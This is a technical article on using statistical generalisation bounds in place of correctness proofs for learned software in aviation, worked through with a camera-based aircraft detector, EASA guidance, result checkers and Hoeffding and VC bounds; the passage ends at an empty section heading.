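# Generalisation arguments in place of correctness proofs for machine-learning software in safety-critical systems

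## How a learned model gets from training to service

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can injure or kill people. In civil aviation, a developer must show the regulator that such software performs its intended function before an aircraft may fly with it. The accepted ways of showing this were developed for programs that engineers write line by line. For a neural network, engineers instead write a training program, which adjusts millions of numbers until a mathematical function fits a collection of examples. Those numbers determine most of what the function does. The software and hardware used for training are very large, and their makers keep parts of them secret, so requiring a proof that all of it works correctly would in practice rule out large neural networks.

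Between July 2020 and May 2021, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which develops and monitors the EU's aviation safety rules, and Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds autonomous flight-control software, looked for an alternative to proving training software correct. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes their approach. Engineers measure the finished model's errors on the machine that will run it in flight, then use the measurement to derive a statistical limit on its errors on unseen inputs. If the limit holds and is tight enough, much of the reason for the proof disappears. The 2024 text reissues a public report from 2021. Under its disclaimer, it binds no one in a future certification, and its worked example is one of Daedalean's own products.

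That product detects other aircraft with a camera on the nose, which takes 12-megapixel colour pictures. Ordinary software masks out the aircraft's own structure, normalises the colours and cuts each picture into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. A neural network then marks each aeroplane, helicopter or drone in a tile with a rectangle, a category and a confidence between 0 and 1. The tracker, which is also ordinary software, links rectangles from successive pictures into tracks and reports the position, size and time to collision of each. The detector supplements existing collision-avoidance equipment, which depends on the other aircraft carrying a matching device. Its operating domain, the conditions under which it has to work, is daylight and good visibility, at 300 feet above the ground or higher. In one version a pilot receives the tracks as advice, and in the other an autonomous flight computer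 acts on them.

### Why a learned function breaks the usual chain of evidence

The tracker can go through certification in the usual way. Under DO-178C, the airborne-software standard that aviation authorities worldwide accept, developers trace every line of code to a requirement and every requirement to code. Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023) explain in *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* that this is meant to ensure that every line is there for a reason and no requirement goes unaddressed. For example, if a requirement is to suppress all detections below a certain height, an engineer can point to the statement that compares the height with the limit, a reviewer can read it, and a tester can try values on either side. Developers must also verify the output of each step in the process. If a tool replaces one of these checks and nobody verifies the tool's output, the tool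 itself must pass tool qualification.

No statement in any program corresponds to "detect a helicopter against a hillside". In *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, a survey from Airbus and the University of Toulouse, Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) identify several gaps between the requirements and the trained model. Developers cannot write the requirement down completely, since no text covers every way a runway (the survey's example) can look in every light and weather, so they collect millions of images and assume these will complete the specification. They cannot trace the learned weights back to the requirements they did write. Training can also leave unintended behaviour in the model that the usual activities neither measure nor prevent. Gariel and colleagues contrast this with radar, where engineers can model every step of a detection from the physics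 upwards. With a camera and a network, they have to train first and analyse the performance statistically afterwards.

Aviation standards also prescribe documented phases with a gate after each, whereas machine-learning teams iterate on data. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) still counts this mismatch as a recurring problem.

EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine-learning applications keeps the requirements-based approach for the system as a whole and adds "learning assurance" for the learned part. Learning assurance covers the planned actions by which developers show that they have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process, and that the model performs well enough on unseen data. Conventional development follows a V, with requirements refined down the left arm and verification carried out up the right. The first project between EASA and Daedalean, whose report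 EASA presented as a first major step towards learning assurance, placed two Vs side by side to form a W. The first V covers managing data, choosing metrics and candidate models, training, and verifying the trained model. The second covers implementing that model on the aircraft's hardware, verifying it there, and then independently checking that the team used suitable data correctly throughout. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) describes the same double V in ED-324/ARP6983, a standard that a joint EUROCAE and SAE working group was then drafting.

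### From labelled images to a trained model

The team collects pictures from flights, and people draw a rectangle round every aircraft in them. The team then splits the labelled tiles into three separate datasets. It uses training data to fit the model, validation data to choose between models, and test data to measure the chosen model's performance. The test data are necessary because the model that scores best on the validation data may have done so partly by luck on those particular tiles. Repeated use makes test results less reliable for the same reason, and Cima and colleagues warn that a team must carefully control any evaluation of several models on the test data.

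Two frames taken half a second apart are nearly the same picture, so splitting the pictures at random would not be enough. Gariel and colleagues want the final dataset to come at least from separate flights, and preferably from an independent party.

Training starts from random weights and proceeds in steps, possibly millions of them. In the forward pass the network computes rectangles for a batch of tiles, and a loss function $L$ turns their disagreement with the labelled rectangles into a single number. In the backward pass the software computes, for every weight, how $L$ would change if that weight rose slightly. The chain rule of calculus makes this possible. If a weight $w_1$ belongs to a function $f$ whose output feeds a function $h$, then

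$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h}\cdot\frac{\partial h}{\partial f}\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_1}.$$

Gradient descent then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, $w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\partial L/\partial w$, where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size. The final weights and the network's structure make up the trained model.

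Gariel and colleagues point out that, if every computation is deterministic, five things determine the detector's output: the training code, the initial weights, the training data, the code that runs the model in flight, and the image. The training code therefore affects the output even though it never runs in flight. A compiler is similar in this respect, but an engineer can compare a compiled program with its source, while a set of weights has no source to compare with.

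### The two environments

The learning environment is the hardware and software on which a team trains and first evaluates the model. The inference environment is the hardware and software that run the finished model in service. Cima and colleagues list the minimum each should offer:

| | Learning environment | Inference environment |
|---|---|---|
| Data throughput | Large | Small, in real time |
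| Forward pass | Yes | Yes |
| Backward pass | Yes | No |
| Performance metrics | Yes | No |
| Safety-critical operation | No | Yes |
| Real-time operation | No | Yes |
| Hardware accelerators | Varied | Custom |

The two jobs have different hardware requirements, though one machine could in principle do both. Cima and colleagues roughly estimate that a detector handling six 12-megapixel pictures a second may have around 100 million parameters and need about ten trillion operations a second. Some ordinary processors have certification evidence and are suitable for the tracker, but they are too slow for the network. Graphics processors (GPUs) are fast enough, but their makers treat much of the internal design as a trade secret. The remaining options are custom chips or chips whose logic the developer can configure, and the developer then has to verify that logic. Training, by contrast, runs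 on racks of commercial GPUs.

The learning software on those racks has four layers. The first is a framework such as TensorFlow or PyTorch, in which an engineer describes the network in a few lines of code. Below it, a kernel library such as NVIDIA's cuDNN supplies fast versions of the standard operations. A job-execution layer such as CUDA runs these operations on the GPU, and a driver controls the device. Data loaders and the team's own training scripts sit on top of the four layers.

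An engineer can call a convolution in a single line of code, but that line does not determine which arithmetic the GPU performs. A convolution slides a small grid of weights across an image and adds up the products. With a 3-by-3 grid and a 4-by-4 input, it takes 36 multiplications and can be written out in a dozen lines of code. That version would leave most of a GPU idle, so the cuDNN library includes several implementations and functions that search for the fastest one for a given input. At a lower level, NVIDIA documents an intermediate instruction language, PTX, but the translation from PTX into the instructions that the chip executes is proprietary and may vary with the hardware.

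The size of the software also makes it harder to review. In April 2021, Cima and colleagues counted more than 9,500 C++ source files and 3,000 Python files in TensorFlow alone. The count is five years old, covers only the top layer, and doesn't measure faults, but it gives an idea of what a line-by-line review would involve. Access to the source code depends more on the supplier. cuDNN and CUDA are proprietary, while AMD's counterparts, MIOpen and ROCm, are open source. A team that rents machines from a cloud provider also has to work out how to establish that those machines executed the expected instructions.

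### Changes on the way to the aircraft

The trained model can initially run only in the learning environment. To move it, the team exports it as a graph of operations with their weights, in a format that doesn't depend on that environment, often Open Neural Network Exchange (ONNX). The export removes anything needed only for training, such as the code that computes gradients, and changes how some operations behave. Dropout, for instance, disables random parts of the network during training but must not do so in flight.

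A graph does not fully specify a model's computation. Two environments may handle the edges of an image differently in an operation of the same name, or give its parameters different default values. In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) add that the arithmetic can also differ. Computers round, so the order of operations matters. In 32-bit floating-point numbers, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 from left to right, and 1 if the subtraction comes first. A description that fixes the number format but not the order of the sums therefore permits several results.

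Two further transformations change the model on purpose. Quantisation replaces 32-bit floating-point numbers with small integers, often of 8 bits, because the aircraft's chip handles integers faster or cannot handle anything else. The usual rule is

$$Q(x) = \mathrm{round}(x/s) - z, \qquad s = \frac{\beta - \alpha}{2^n - 1},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the ends of the range to cover, $n$ is the number of bits and $z$ shifts the zero point. For a range from −1 to 1 and 8 bits, $s$ is about 0.00784. With $z = 0$, a weight of 0.3 becomes the integer 38, which converts back to about 0.298. The loss is tiny, but it occurs throughout the network, and values beyond the range lose more because the rule clips them. The intermediate results need scales as well. Dynamic quantisation computes these afresh for each input, at a cost in time. Static quantisation fixes them beforehand from a sample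 of data, so a poor sample gives poor scales. In quantisation-aware training the software simulates the rounding while the weights can still adjust to it.

Pruning removes the weights, or whole groups of weights, that contribute least. A typical procedure scores the components, deletes the lowest-scoring ones, trains the remainder a little more, and repeats. Cima and colleagues cite an experiment by Li and colleagues that cut about 30 per cent of the arithmetic from two image classifiers. On a standard benchmark of small pictures, one classifier's error went from 6.75 to 6.60 per cent and the other's from 6.96 to 6.94. The benchmark did not involve air traffic, but the result shows that a much-altered network can keep its average accuracy. Cima and colleagues think it is hard to show that a pruned network gives the same answer as the original on each input.

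The last step is compilation, in which a model compiler turns the graph into instructions for the chosen chip. Some of the compiler's changes are harmless, such as replacing 20 × 3 × 2 with 120, but others affect rounding. Valot and colleagues mention chips that multiply and add in one operation with extra precision, and intermediate results that lose digits when the compiled program moves them to memory. The result of all these steps is the inference model, whose weights stay frozen in flight. It must always deliver its rectangles on time. The tracker, which can bridge a missed frame or discard a stray detection, filters out some of the model's mistakes before they reach the pilot or the flight computer.

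### Measured error and out-of-sample error

To measure a model, the team needs a rule $m$ that scores one answer against its label. Let $m$ be 1 if the network misses an aircraft in a tile or marks one that is not there, and 0 otherwise. The measured error of a model $\hat f$ on a dataset $D$ is the average score,

$$E(\hat f, D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,\,y)\,\in\,D} m\big(\hat f(x),\, y\big),$$

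where $x$ is a tile, $y$ its label and $|D|$ the number of tiles. On the training data this average is the in-sample error. (EASA's glossary is looser and counts validation and test data as "in sample" too.) The out-of-sample error is the expected score on new tiles from the same distribution as the data, and the generalisation gap is the out-of-sample error minus the in-sample error.

Suppose the detector gets 100 of 10,000 training tiles wrong, and would get 3 per cent wrong over all the tiles that flights in its operating domain could produce. Its in-sample error is 1 per cent, its out-of-sample error is 3 per cent, and the gap is 2 percentage points. Nobody can observe the out-of-sample error directly, because nobody can collect all those tiles, but the team can estimate it by running the model on test tiles. If the model gets 56 of 2,000 test tiles wrong, the measured error is 2.8 per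 cent. Statistical bounds describe how far the true figure may lie from such a measurement. All of this applies only to tiles from the same distribution, so the error on pictures taken at dusk, outside the detector's operating domain, could be any size.

The team can repeat the count after quantisation, on the aircraft's own hardware. If they find 60 mistakes, the measured error has risen from 2.8 to 3.0 per cent. The same rise could come from new mistakes on four tiles, or from new mistakes on thirty tiles and corrections on twenty-six others.

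## The argument, premise by premise

Two versions of the quantised detector, one with four new mistakes and one with thirty, can have the same measured error. Whether that difference matters depends on which of two routes described by Cima and colleagues the team uses to justify the inference model. On the carry-over route, the team establishes a limit on the trained model's out-of-sample error, then shows that the transformation preserved it. On the direct route, the team derives the limit from the inference model's own errors on the aircraft's hardware. Cima and colleagues call the carry-over route the obvious method but doubt that a team can always complete it, and offer the direct route as the alternative.

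### Carrying a guarantee over from the trained model

Let $\hat f$ be the trained model, $T$ the transformation and $T\hat f$ the inference model. The strongest condition a team could place on $T$ is that both models give equal outputs on every input:

$$(T\hat f)(x) = \hat f(x) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

If the inference model computed exactly the same function as the trained model, every property of the trained model's outputs would also hold for the inference model. To show this, the team would have to know exactly what the learning environment computes, which closed drivers and thousands of source files make very hard. It would also have to compare two quite different machines, which may round differently. Quantisation and most pruning change the function by design, so they usually rule out equality. Cima and colleagues describe equality across the whole conversion as "likely unreachable",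 although a team may well be able to prove that some individual steps, such as computing constants in advance, leave the function unchanged.

A weaker condition allows the outputs to differ by less than a small amount $\varepsilon$, still on every input:

$$m\big(\hat f(x),\,(T\hat f)(x)\big) < \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x.$$

If $m$ is a distance, the triangle inequality shows what carries over. Let $f(x)$ be the correct answer for tile $x$. Then

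$$m\big((T\hat f)(x), f(x)\big) \;\le\; m\big((T\hat f)(x), \hat f(x)\big) + m\big(\hat f(x), f(x)\big) \;<\; \varepsilon + m\big(\hat f(x), f(x)\big),$$

so the inference model is at most $\varepsilon$ further from the truth than the trained model. The difficulty is in the words "for every $x$". If each colour value takes 8 bits, the number of possible tiles of 512 by 512 pixels has about 1.9 million digits, so no amount of testing will cover them and the team needs a mathematical analysis of the whole network. Even a successful analysis may concern the wrong quantity. Suppose the detector reports an aircraft when its confidence reaches 0.5. Confidences of 0.501 and 0.499 are only 0.002 apart, yet one model reports the aircraft and the other does not.

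The weakest of the three conditions requires the models to be equal or close on average, over the inputs that operation will produce:

$$P\big((T\hat f)(x) = \hat f(x)\big) > 1 - \varepsilon' \quad\text{or}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[m\big(\hat f(x), (T\hat f)(x)\big)\big] < \varepsilon.$$

A team can estimate these quantities by running both models on the same sample. One version of the quantised detector makes four new mistakes, so its scores differ from the trained model's on 4 of 2,000 tiles, or 0.2 per cent. The other makes thirty new mistakes and corrects twenty-six, so its scores differ on 56 tiles, or 2.8 per cent. A standard test-set bound puts the trained model's out-of-sample error below about 3.8 per cent, with 99 per cent confidence. If the measured disagreement were exact, the limit carried over to the quantised detector would be 4.0 per cent for the first version and 6.6 per cent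 for the second. The disagreement rate has its own sampling error, which loosens both limits.

Cima and colleagues think it may be very challenging to measure the effect meaningfully under any of these conditions after a complete change of hardware and software. Pruning adds another complication because it usually involves more training, which returns the model to the learning environment. Cima and colleagues also allow other conditions, such as a proof that if the trained model has some property, the inference model has it too. But even a perfect transformation can only pass on a guarantee that the trained model already has. That guarantee depends on measurements in the learning environment, and a team may be unable to show that those measurements are trustworthy enough for safety-critical use.

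### Measuring the inference model directly

The direct route avoids this difficulty because statistical bounds usually don't depend on how training arrived at the weights. A typical bound depends on the measured error, the amount of data and the class of models to which the model belongs, such as all possible weights for one network structure. If one team trains a detector with correct gradient code and another with faulty gradient code, and each detector gets 60 of 2,000 fresh test tiles wrong, the same upper limit on the true error rate applies to both, about 4.0 per cent at 99 per cent confidence. The faulty code would probably have produced a worse detector, but that detector would then have made more mistakes on the test tiles.

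The bound does not depend on how the weights were produced, so the team can run the inference model on dataset $D$ in the inference environment, measure its error $E(T\hat f, D)$, and derive the limit from that. The calculation no longer uses the trained model's own limit. Both versions of the quantised detector get 60 tiles wrong, so both have the same limit.

Cima and colleagues build this into a four-step strategy:

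1. During training, the team carries out any optimisation that needs further training, such as pruning or quantisation-aware training.
2. It evaluates how well the trained model generalises and examines how the learning process behaved.
3. When it converts the model for the aircraft, it evaluates the effect of each transformation, for example against one of the three conditions. The purpose is mostly traceability.
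4. In the inference environment, it verifies whatever it could not show in the learning environment or carry over with enough assurance. It also compares the errors of the trained and inference models on the various datasets.

The fourth step determines how strict the second has to be. If the team demonstrates generalisation directly on the inference model, it can rely less on the trained model's results. Smoothly falling training and validation losses are still a useful sanity check, but for a neural network they are much harder to turn into a guarantee.

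Pruning and quantisation usually make a model simpler, and a uniform bound for a simpler class of models may need less data to reach the same limit. However, a suitable bound for that class may not have been derived yet.

Cima and colleagues also worry that the aircraft's computer, which wasn't designed for high throughput, may be too slow to process a large dataset. For their detector this looks manageable. A 12-megapixel picture fills 54 tiles, so a computer that handles six pictures a second processes 324 tiles a second. It would process a million tiles in less than an hour, provided the team can feed in stored pictures as fast as the camera would.

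### The five premises

The direct route needs more than a bound and a measurement. Written out in full, it has five premises:

1. The bound holds however the model was produced, as long as the model belongs to the class that the bound covers.
2. The team kept the datasets apart and computed the error correctly.
3. The platform behaves in service as it did during the measurement.
4. The data represent operation, and the metric captures the hazard.
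5. The bound is tight enough for the failure rate that the system requires.

Let $H$ be the rate of hazardous mistakes per tile in service, $E_{\text{out}}$ the inference model's out-of-sample error, $B$ the bound that the team computes, and $R$ the highest rate that the safety assessment allows. The argument is then a chain of inequalities:

$$H \;\le\; E_{\text{out}}(T\hat f) \;\le\; B \;\le\; R.$$

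Premises 3 and 4 support the left-hand inequality because the same function runs in flight, on the same kind of pictures, and every hazardous mistake counts as a mistake in the score. Premises 1 and 2 give the middle inequality, with a stated confidence such as 99 per cent, and premise 5 is the right-hand one. Together, the premises imply that hazardous mistakes are no more frequent than the safety assessment allows. The argument does not require the gradient code, the kernel library or the driver of the training machines to be correct. With $B$ at 4 per cent, it succeeds if $R$ is 5 per cent and fails if $R$ is 1 per cent.

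A doubt about the system therefore has force only if it reaches one of the premises:

| Doubt | Premise it attacks |
|---|---|
| The gradient code gave wrong values during training | None |
| The bound covers the original network structure, but the aircraft runs a different one | 1: the bound covers the model |
| A data loader copied test tiles into the training data | 2: separate data, correct error |
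| The scoring script counts a missed drone as a correct answer | 2: separate data, correct error |
| The chip's driver changed after the measurement | 3: same behaviour in service |
| The data contain no helicopters over snow | 4: representative data, relevant metric |
| The score gives a distant aircraft the same weight as one on a collision course | 4: representative data, relevant metric |
| 2,000 tiles cannot support a limit of one mistake in a million | 5: a tight enough bound |

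The row with "None" is the reason for making the argument. The argument still depends on the data loader and the scoring script, which are also learning software. It tolerates faults in code that only shapes the weights, but not in code that handles the evidence. Scoring usually has to run on another computer, because the inference environment has no need to produce performance metrics. A program that compares rectangles with labels is short enough for an engineer to review, unlike a deep-learning framework.

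Premise 2 affects the two kinds of bound differently. A uniform bound holds for every model in the class simultaneously, so a team can apply it to the error on the training data. A test-set bound requires data that played no part in producing the model. The University of York's assurance guidance, *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, also requires test data to be disjoint from the learning data. The rule extends to the transformations. If the sample used to set the scales for static quantisation includes test tiles, the test data have played a part in producing the inference model. Repeated selection also matters. Cima and colleagues note that the final bound depends on the number of training and validation cycles, but not on what happened in each one.

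Premise 3 is weaker than the assumption Cima and colleagues make. Their bounds apply to mathematical functions, so they assume that the inference environment computes the function in the model's graph, apart from rounding errors that the bound can allow for. A uniform bound needs this assumption because a chip that computes a different function may fall outside the class of models the bound covers. A weaker assumption is enough for a test-set bound. If the chip mishandles the edges of every picture in the same way during the test and in flight, the measured error already includes the resulting mistakes.

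For premise 4, the team needs a description of operation to judge the data against. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) describes how EASA's guidance now requires developers to define an operating domain for the learned part of a system and use it to guide how they select, collect and prepare the data.

### What the 2021 authors kept

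Cima and colleagues write only that the direct route "might prevent part of the concerns on the learning environment". They relax the analysis of the transformations but still require some traceability between the trained and the inference model, and they say the team should analyse the differences between the two "in any case". The learning environment may still need tool qualification, depending on how a team uses each tool and verifies its output.

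The quantised detector shows why the comparison is worth keeping. On the direct route, the version with four new mistakes and the version with fifty-six changed scores have the same limit. An engineer comparing outputs tile by tile would still want to know why rounding the weights altered so many answers. The cause might be a poor sample used to set the quantisation scales, or an operation that the two environments define differently. Such a fault might do more damage on pictures that the dataset under-represents, where premise 4 is already weak. Comparing only the two average errors, which Cima and colleagues call a useful sanity check, would not reveal the fault.

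In their chapter on explainability, however, they go much further and write that correct data and learning assurance "provide a mathematical proof of the correctness of the system". The five premises don't support this. A team can use them to prove only an upper limit on how often the model is wrong, at a chosen level of confidence, and a detector that misses 3 per cent of aircraft can satisfy such a limit.

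Daedalean also had a commercial interest in the outcome. It was working with the avionics manufacturers Honeywell Aerospace and Avidyne to bring machine-learning products to market, and a rule requiring proof of the training software would have hindered that work. This is a reason to examine each premise closely, though it doesn't make any of them false. The text binds no regulator, but EASA (2021) said when announcing the project's results that it had already used findings from both projects with Daedalean in drafting its first guidance for machine learning that assists a human.

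### Older ways to check a product instead of its producer

Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, developed a theory of result checkers, which are meant to let a user trust a result without trusting the program that produced it. Suppose a program $P$ is meant to compute a function $f$, and a user has run it on an input $x_0$. A checker is a second program, which may call $P$ and make random choices. It accepts with high probability if $P$ is correct on every input, and rejects with high probability if $P(x_0)$ is wrong. If $P(x_0)$ is right but $P$ makes mistakes on other inputs, the checker may do either.

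Sorting is a simple example. Given the list 7, 3, 9, 3, a correct program returns 3, 3, 7, 9. A checker can run through the output and confirm that no number is smaller than the one before it, but this isn't enough, because a faulty program might return 3, 7, 9, 9. The checker also has to confirm that both lists contain the same numbers, each the same number of times. UC Davis' *Lecture 11* shows how to do this with polynomials. For an input $a_1, \dots, a_N$ and an output $b_1, \dots, b_N$, let

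$$P(x) = (x-a_1)(x-a_2)\cdots(x-a_N), \qquad Q(x) = (x-b_1)(x-b_2)\cdots(x-b_N).$$

If the lists match, the polynomials are identical. If they don't, the polynomials can agree at no more than $N-1$ points, so the checker evaluates both at a random point. At $x = 10$, the input above gives $3 \times 7 \times 1 \times 7 = 147$ and the faulty output gives $7 \times 3 \times 1 \times 1 = 21$, so the checker rejects the output. If the lists have 1,000 numbers and the checker picks the point at random from a trillion whole numbers, a wrong list passes with probability less than one in a billion.

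Suppose a sorting program loses a number on one list in 10,000. An engineer tests it on 2,000 random lists whose correct order is known. The chance that it sorts all 2,000 correctly is $0.9999^{2000}$, or about 82 per cent, so the program will probably pass. The engineer can truthfully report that its error rate is low, but a user whose list triggers the fault gets a wrong answer and no warning. With the checker running alongside, the faulty output fails the comparison, so the user knows to discard it.

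Both methods involve probability, but the randomness comes from different sources. The sorting checker's small chance of failure comes from its own random choice of $x$, so it applies to every list, however unusual. The confidence level of a test-set bound comes from the random choice of test examples, so the bound covers an average over lists like those in the sample and does not certify any particular output.

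A checker of this kind would make the detector safer, but nobody can write one, because the definition of a picture containing a helicopter, unlike that of a sorted list, does not fit in a sentence. A program that could reliably decide whether the rectangles on a new tile are right would itself be a better detector. In testing, people do the checker's job by labelling the pictures beforehand, but they cannot label pictures that the camera has yet to take. The tracker cannot do this job either, because it would accept a mistake that persists from frame to frame.

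Result checking and the direct route both have the benefit of moving most of the trust from a large program to a small one. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, take this further by having the main program return a witness, a piece of evidence that makes its answer easy to check. For example, a program may have to decide whether the points of a network can be coloured with two colours so that no link joins two points of the same colour. If the answer is yes, the witness is the colouring. If it is no, the witness is a closed loop with an odd number of links, which makes such a colouring impossible. The checker is so simple that it may be feasible to prove it correct formally even when this is not feasible for the main program. McConnell and colleagues criticise Blum and Kannan for allowing complicated checkers while assuming that they are correct. *Does Your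 Result Checker Really Check?* (2004), which applies formal methods to checkers from a commercial library, also warns that writing checkers is error-prone. The same concern applies to the scoring script under premise 2.

Translation validation applies a similar idea to compilers. Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman, in *Translation Validation*, observe that a proof of a compiler is extremely complex and must be redone whenever the compiler changes, which discourages improvements. They leave the compiler unproved and check each run. An analyser tries to prove that the compiled program correctly implements the source program. If it succeeds, a small separate program checks the proof. If it fails, it produces a counterexample, a scenario in which the two programs behave differently.

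Their example is a program that reads a number, counts down to 1 and then reads another. The compiled version has extra variables and takes several steps for each step of the original. At one point in every cycle, though, its variables match those of the original, and the analyser builds its proof on that correspondence. Even a compiler with a correctness proof may use the method for some of its parts. The Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers* reports that the developers of CompCert, one such compiler, found it much easier to validate each assignment of variables to the processor's registers than to prove that the code choosing the assignment is correct.

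Translation validation gives a stronger result than a test set, because it covers every input to the compiled program. It would establish equal outputs, the strongest condition in the carry-over route, for one particular transformation. A team might therefore use it to check the instructions on the aircraft's chip against the exported graph, provided that the graph's description fixes the order of the sums and the rounding. Quantisation fails such a check because it changes the outputs by design. Translation validation cannot check training, because the analyser needs a source program that defines the right behaviour, and the team has only labelled pictures for the detector.

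## What a measured error proves about unseen inputs

Premises 1 and 5 concern the step from labelled pictures to pictures the camera has yet to take. Premise 1, that the bound holds however the team produced the model, is a theorem that applies only under certain conditions. Premise 5, that the bound is tight enough, depends on the error rate the safety assessment allows, and for the lowest rates no feasible test set is large enough.

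### A bound from untouched test data

Suppose the team draws $n$ test tiles independently from the distribution the model will face in operation, and sets $Z_i = 1$ if the model gets tile $i$ wrong and $Z_i = 0$ otherwise. The measured error $E$ is the average of these scores. If the team fixed the model before drawing the tiles, the scores are independent and each has the same expected value, the out-of-sample error $E_{\text{out}}$. Estimating $E_{\text{out}}$ is then like estimating the bias of a coin from $n$ tosses.

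Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, limits how far such an average can stray from its expected value:

$$P\big(|E - E_{\text{out}}| \ge \varepsilon\big) \;\le\; 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

The proof is short. For any positive number $\lambda$, Markov's inequality and the independence of the scores give

$$P\big(E_{\text{out}} - E \ge \varepsilon\big) \;\le\; e^{-\lambda n\varepsilon}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda(E_{\text{out}} - Z_i)}\big].$$

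Hoeffding showed that each factor in the product is at most $e^{\lambda^2/8}$ if the scores lie between 0 and 1. The right-hand side is therefore at most $e^{-\lambda n\varepsilon + n\lambda^2/8}$. This bound is smallest at $\lambda = 4\varepsilon$, where it equals $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The same argument covers errors in the other direction, which accounts for the factor of 2.

Setting the limit equal to a small probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the test-set bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

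$$|E - E_{\text{out}}| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For a margin of 0.01 at 95 per cent confidence, the team needs $n = \ln(40)/(2 \times 0.01^2)$, or 18,445 tiles. Current research still uses the same square root, for example in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026), where it limits the error in one measured quantity within a longer bound for language models.

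The derivation requires scores between 0 and 1, independent tiles and a model that the team fixed beforehand. It does not depend on the number of weights, the loss function, the gradient code or the GPU. The bound would hold for a model with random weights just as it does for a carefully trained one, although the random model's measured error would be very high.

Hoeffding's inequality applies only if the team fixed the model before drawing the test tiles. A program that stored those tiles with their labels and reported "no aircraft" for every other picture would have a measured error of zero, yet it would miss every aircraft in flight. The inequality doesn't apply here because the program depends on which tiles the team drew, so its scores don't behave like fresh tosses of a coin.

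The 95 per cent describes how often the procedure gives a margin that contains the true error. If many teams each drew a new test set and computed the margin, the true error would lie outside it for at most 5 per cent of them. A team cannot tell from its own result whether it is among that 5 per cent.

Hoeffding's inequality is also conservative, because it must hold even for scores that vary as much as possible. For a detector with 60 mistakes in 2,000 tiles, the one-sided version at 99 per cent confidence adds 3.4 percentage points to the measured 3.0 per cent, giving a limit of 6.4 per cent. The 4.0 per cent in the earlier example comes from the exact binomial calculation, which finds the highest error rate at which 60 or fewer mistakes would still have a 1 per cent chance. A team should use the exact calculation for right-or-wrong scores. Hoeffding's inequality is still useful for graded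 scores, such as the overlap between two rectangles.

### A bound for every model in the class

The training data fail the condition, because the software chose the weights to suit them. To conclude anything from the error on the training data, the team needs a uniform bound. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, propose feeding such bounds into the calculation of hazard rates, and give their typical form. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model $h$ in a class $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

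$$E_{\text{out}}(h) \;\le\; E(h, D) + f(\mathcal{H}, D, \delta).$$

A class of $k$ models shows where the extra term comes from. Each model has a probability of at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$ of a measured error that is off by $\varepsilon$ or more. The probability that this happens to at least one of them is at most $k$ times as large. Solving for $\varepsilon$ again gives

$$|E(h, D) - E_{\text{out}}(h)| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}} \quad \text{for all } k \text{ models at once}.$$

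The limit holds for every model in the class, so it holds however the model is chosen, whether by gradient descent, by a faulty program or at random.

A neural network with real-valued weights belongs to an infinite class, so $k$ is useless there. Vapnik and Chervonenkis replaced it with the number of different answer patterns that the class can produce on a finite sample. The VC dimension $d_{\text{vc}}$ is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. Straight lines in a plane can split three points in a triangle in all eight ways, but no arrangement of four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. Once a sample is larger than $d_{\text{vc}}$, the number of patterns grows far more slowly than $2^n$, and this makes a limit possible. Cima and colleagues give it in this form: with probability greater than $1-\delta$ over all datasets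 of size $|D|$,

$$\text{generalisation gap} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{d_{\text{vc}}\log(2|D|/d_{\text{vc}}) + \log(1/\delta)}{|D|}}.$$

For a network with $W$ weights, $L$ layers and the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, Cima and colleagues cite a result by Bartlett and colleagues that the VC dimension is $d_{\text{vc}} = O(WL\log W)$. The generalisation bound therefore depends on the network's structure, the amount of data and the confidence, but not on the training run. Cima and colleagues conclude that the optimiser and the number of passes over the data are "in theory irrelevant". They add that for convex problems, where every downhill path leads to the best solution, a team might instead derive a bound from the number of optimisation steps. Training a neural network isn't a convex problem, so this alternative doesn't apply.

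For a network with a million weights and 20 layers, $d_{\text{vc}}$ is about $10^6 \times 20 \times 13.8$, or 276 million, if we drop the constant hidden in the $O$ and use natural logarithms. For a gap of at most 0.01, the formula requires about $3.4 \times 10^{13}$ examples. The aircraft's computer, at 324 tiles a second, would take more than 3,000 years to process them. The detector has a hundred times as many weights as this network. With 276 million examples, as many as the dimension, the formula limits the gap only to 83 percentage points. The hidden constant makes these figures rough, but no plausible value for it would make the limit useful.

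Experiments with random labels show why the bound is so loose. EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of the MLEAP research project, describes how Zhang and colleagues trained image classifiers on pictures with randomly assigned labels. The networks memorised the entire dataset, and training took only slightly longer than with the true labels. If there are ten equally common categories, a network that has memorised random labels makes no mistakes on the training pictures but gets nine out of ten new ones wrong, so its gap is 0.9. A bound that depends only on the model class and the amount of data has to allow for this network too, because it has the same structure as a network trained on the true labels.

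Premises 1 and 5 are therefore in tension when a team relies on the training error. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis bound holds for any training process because it covers the worst model that any process could have picked, and covering that model makes the bound useless.

### Which data support which bound

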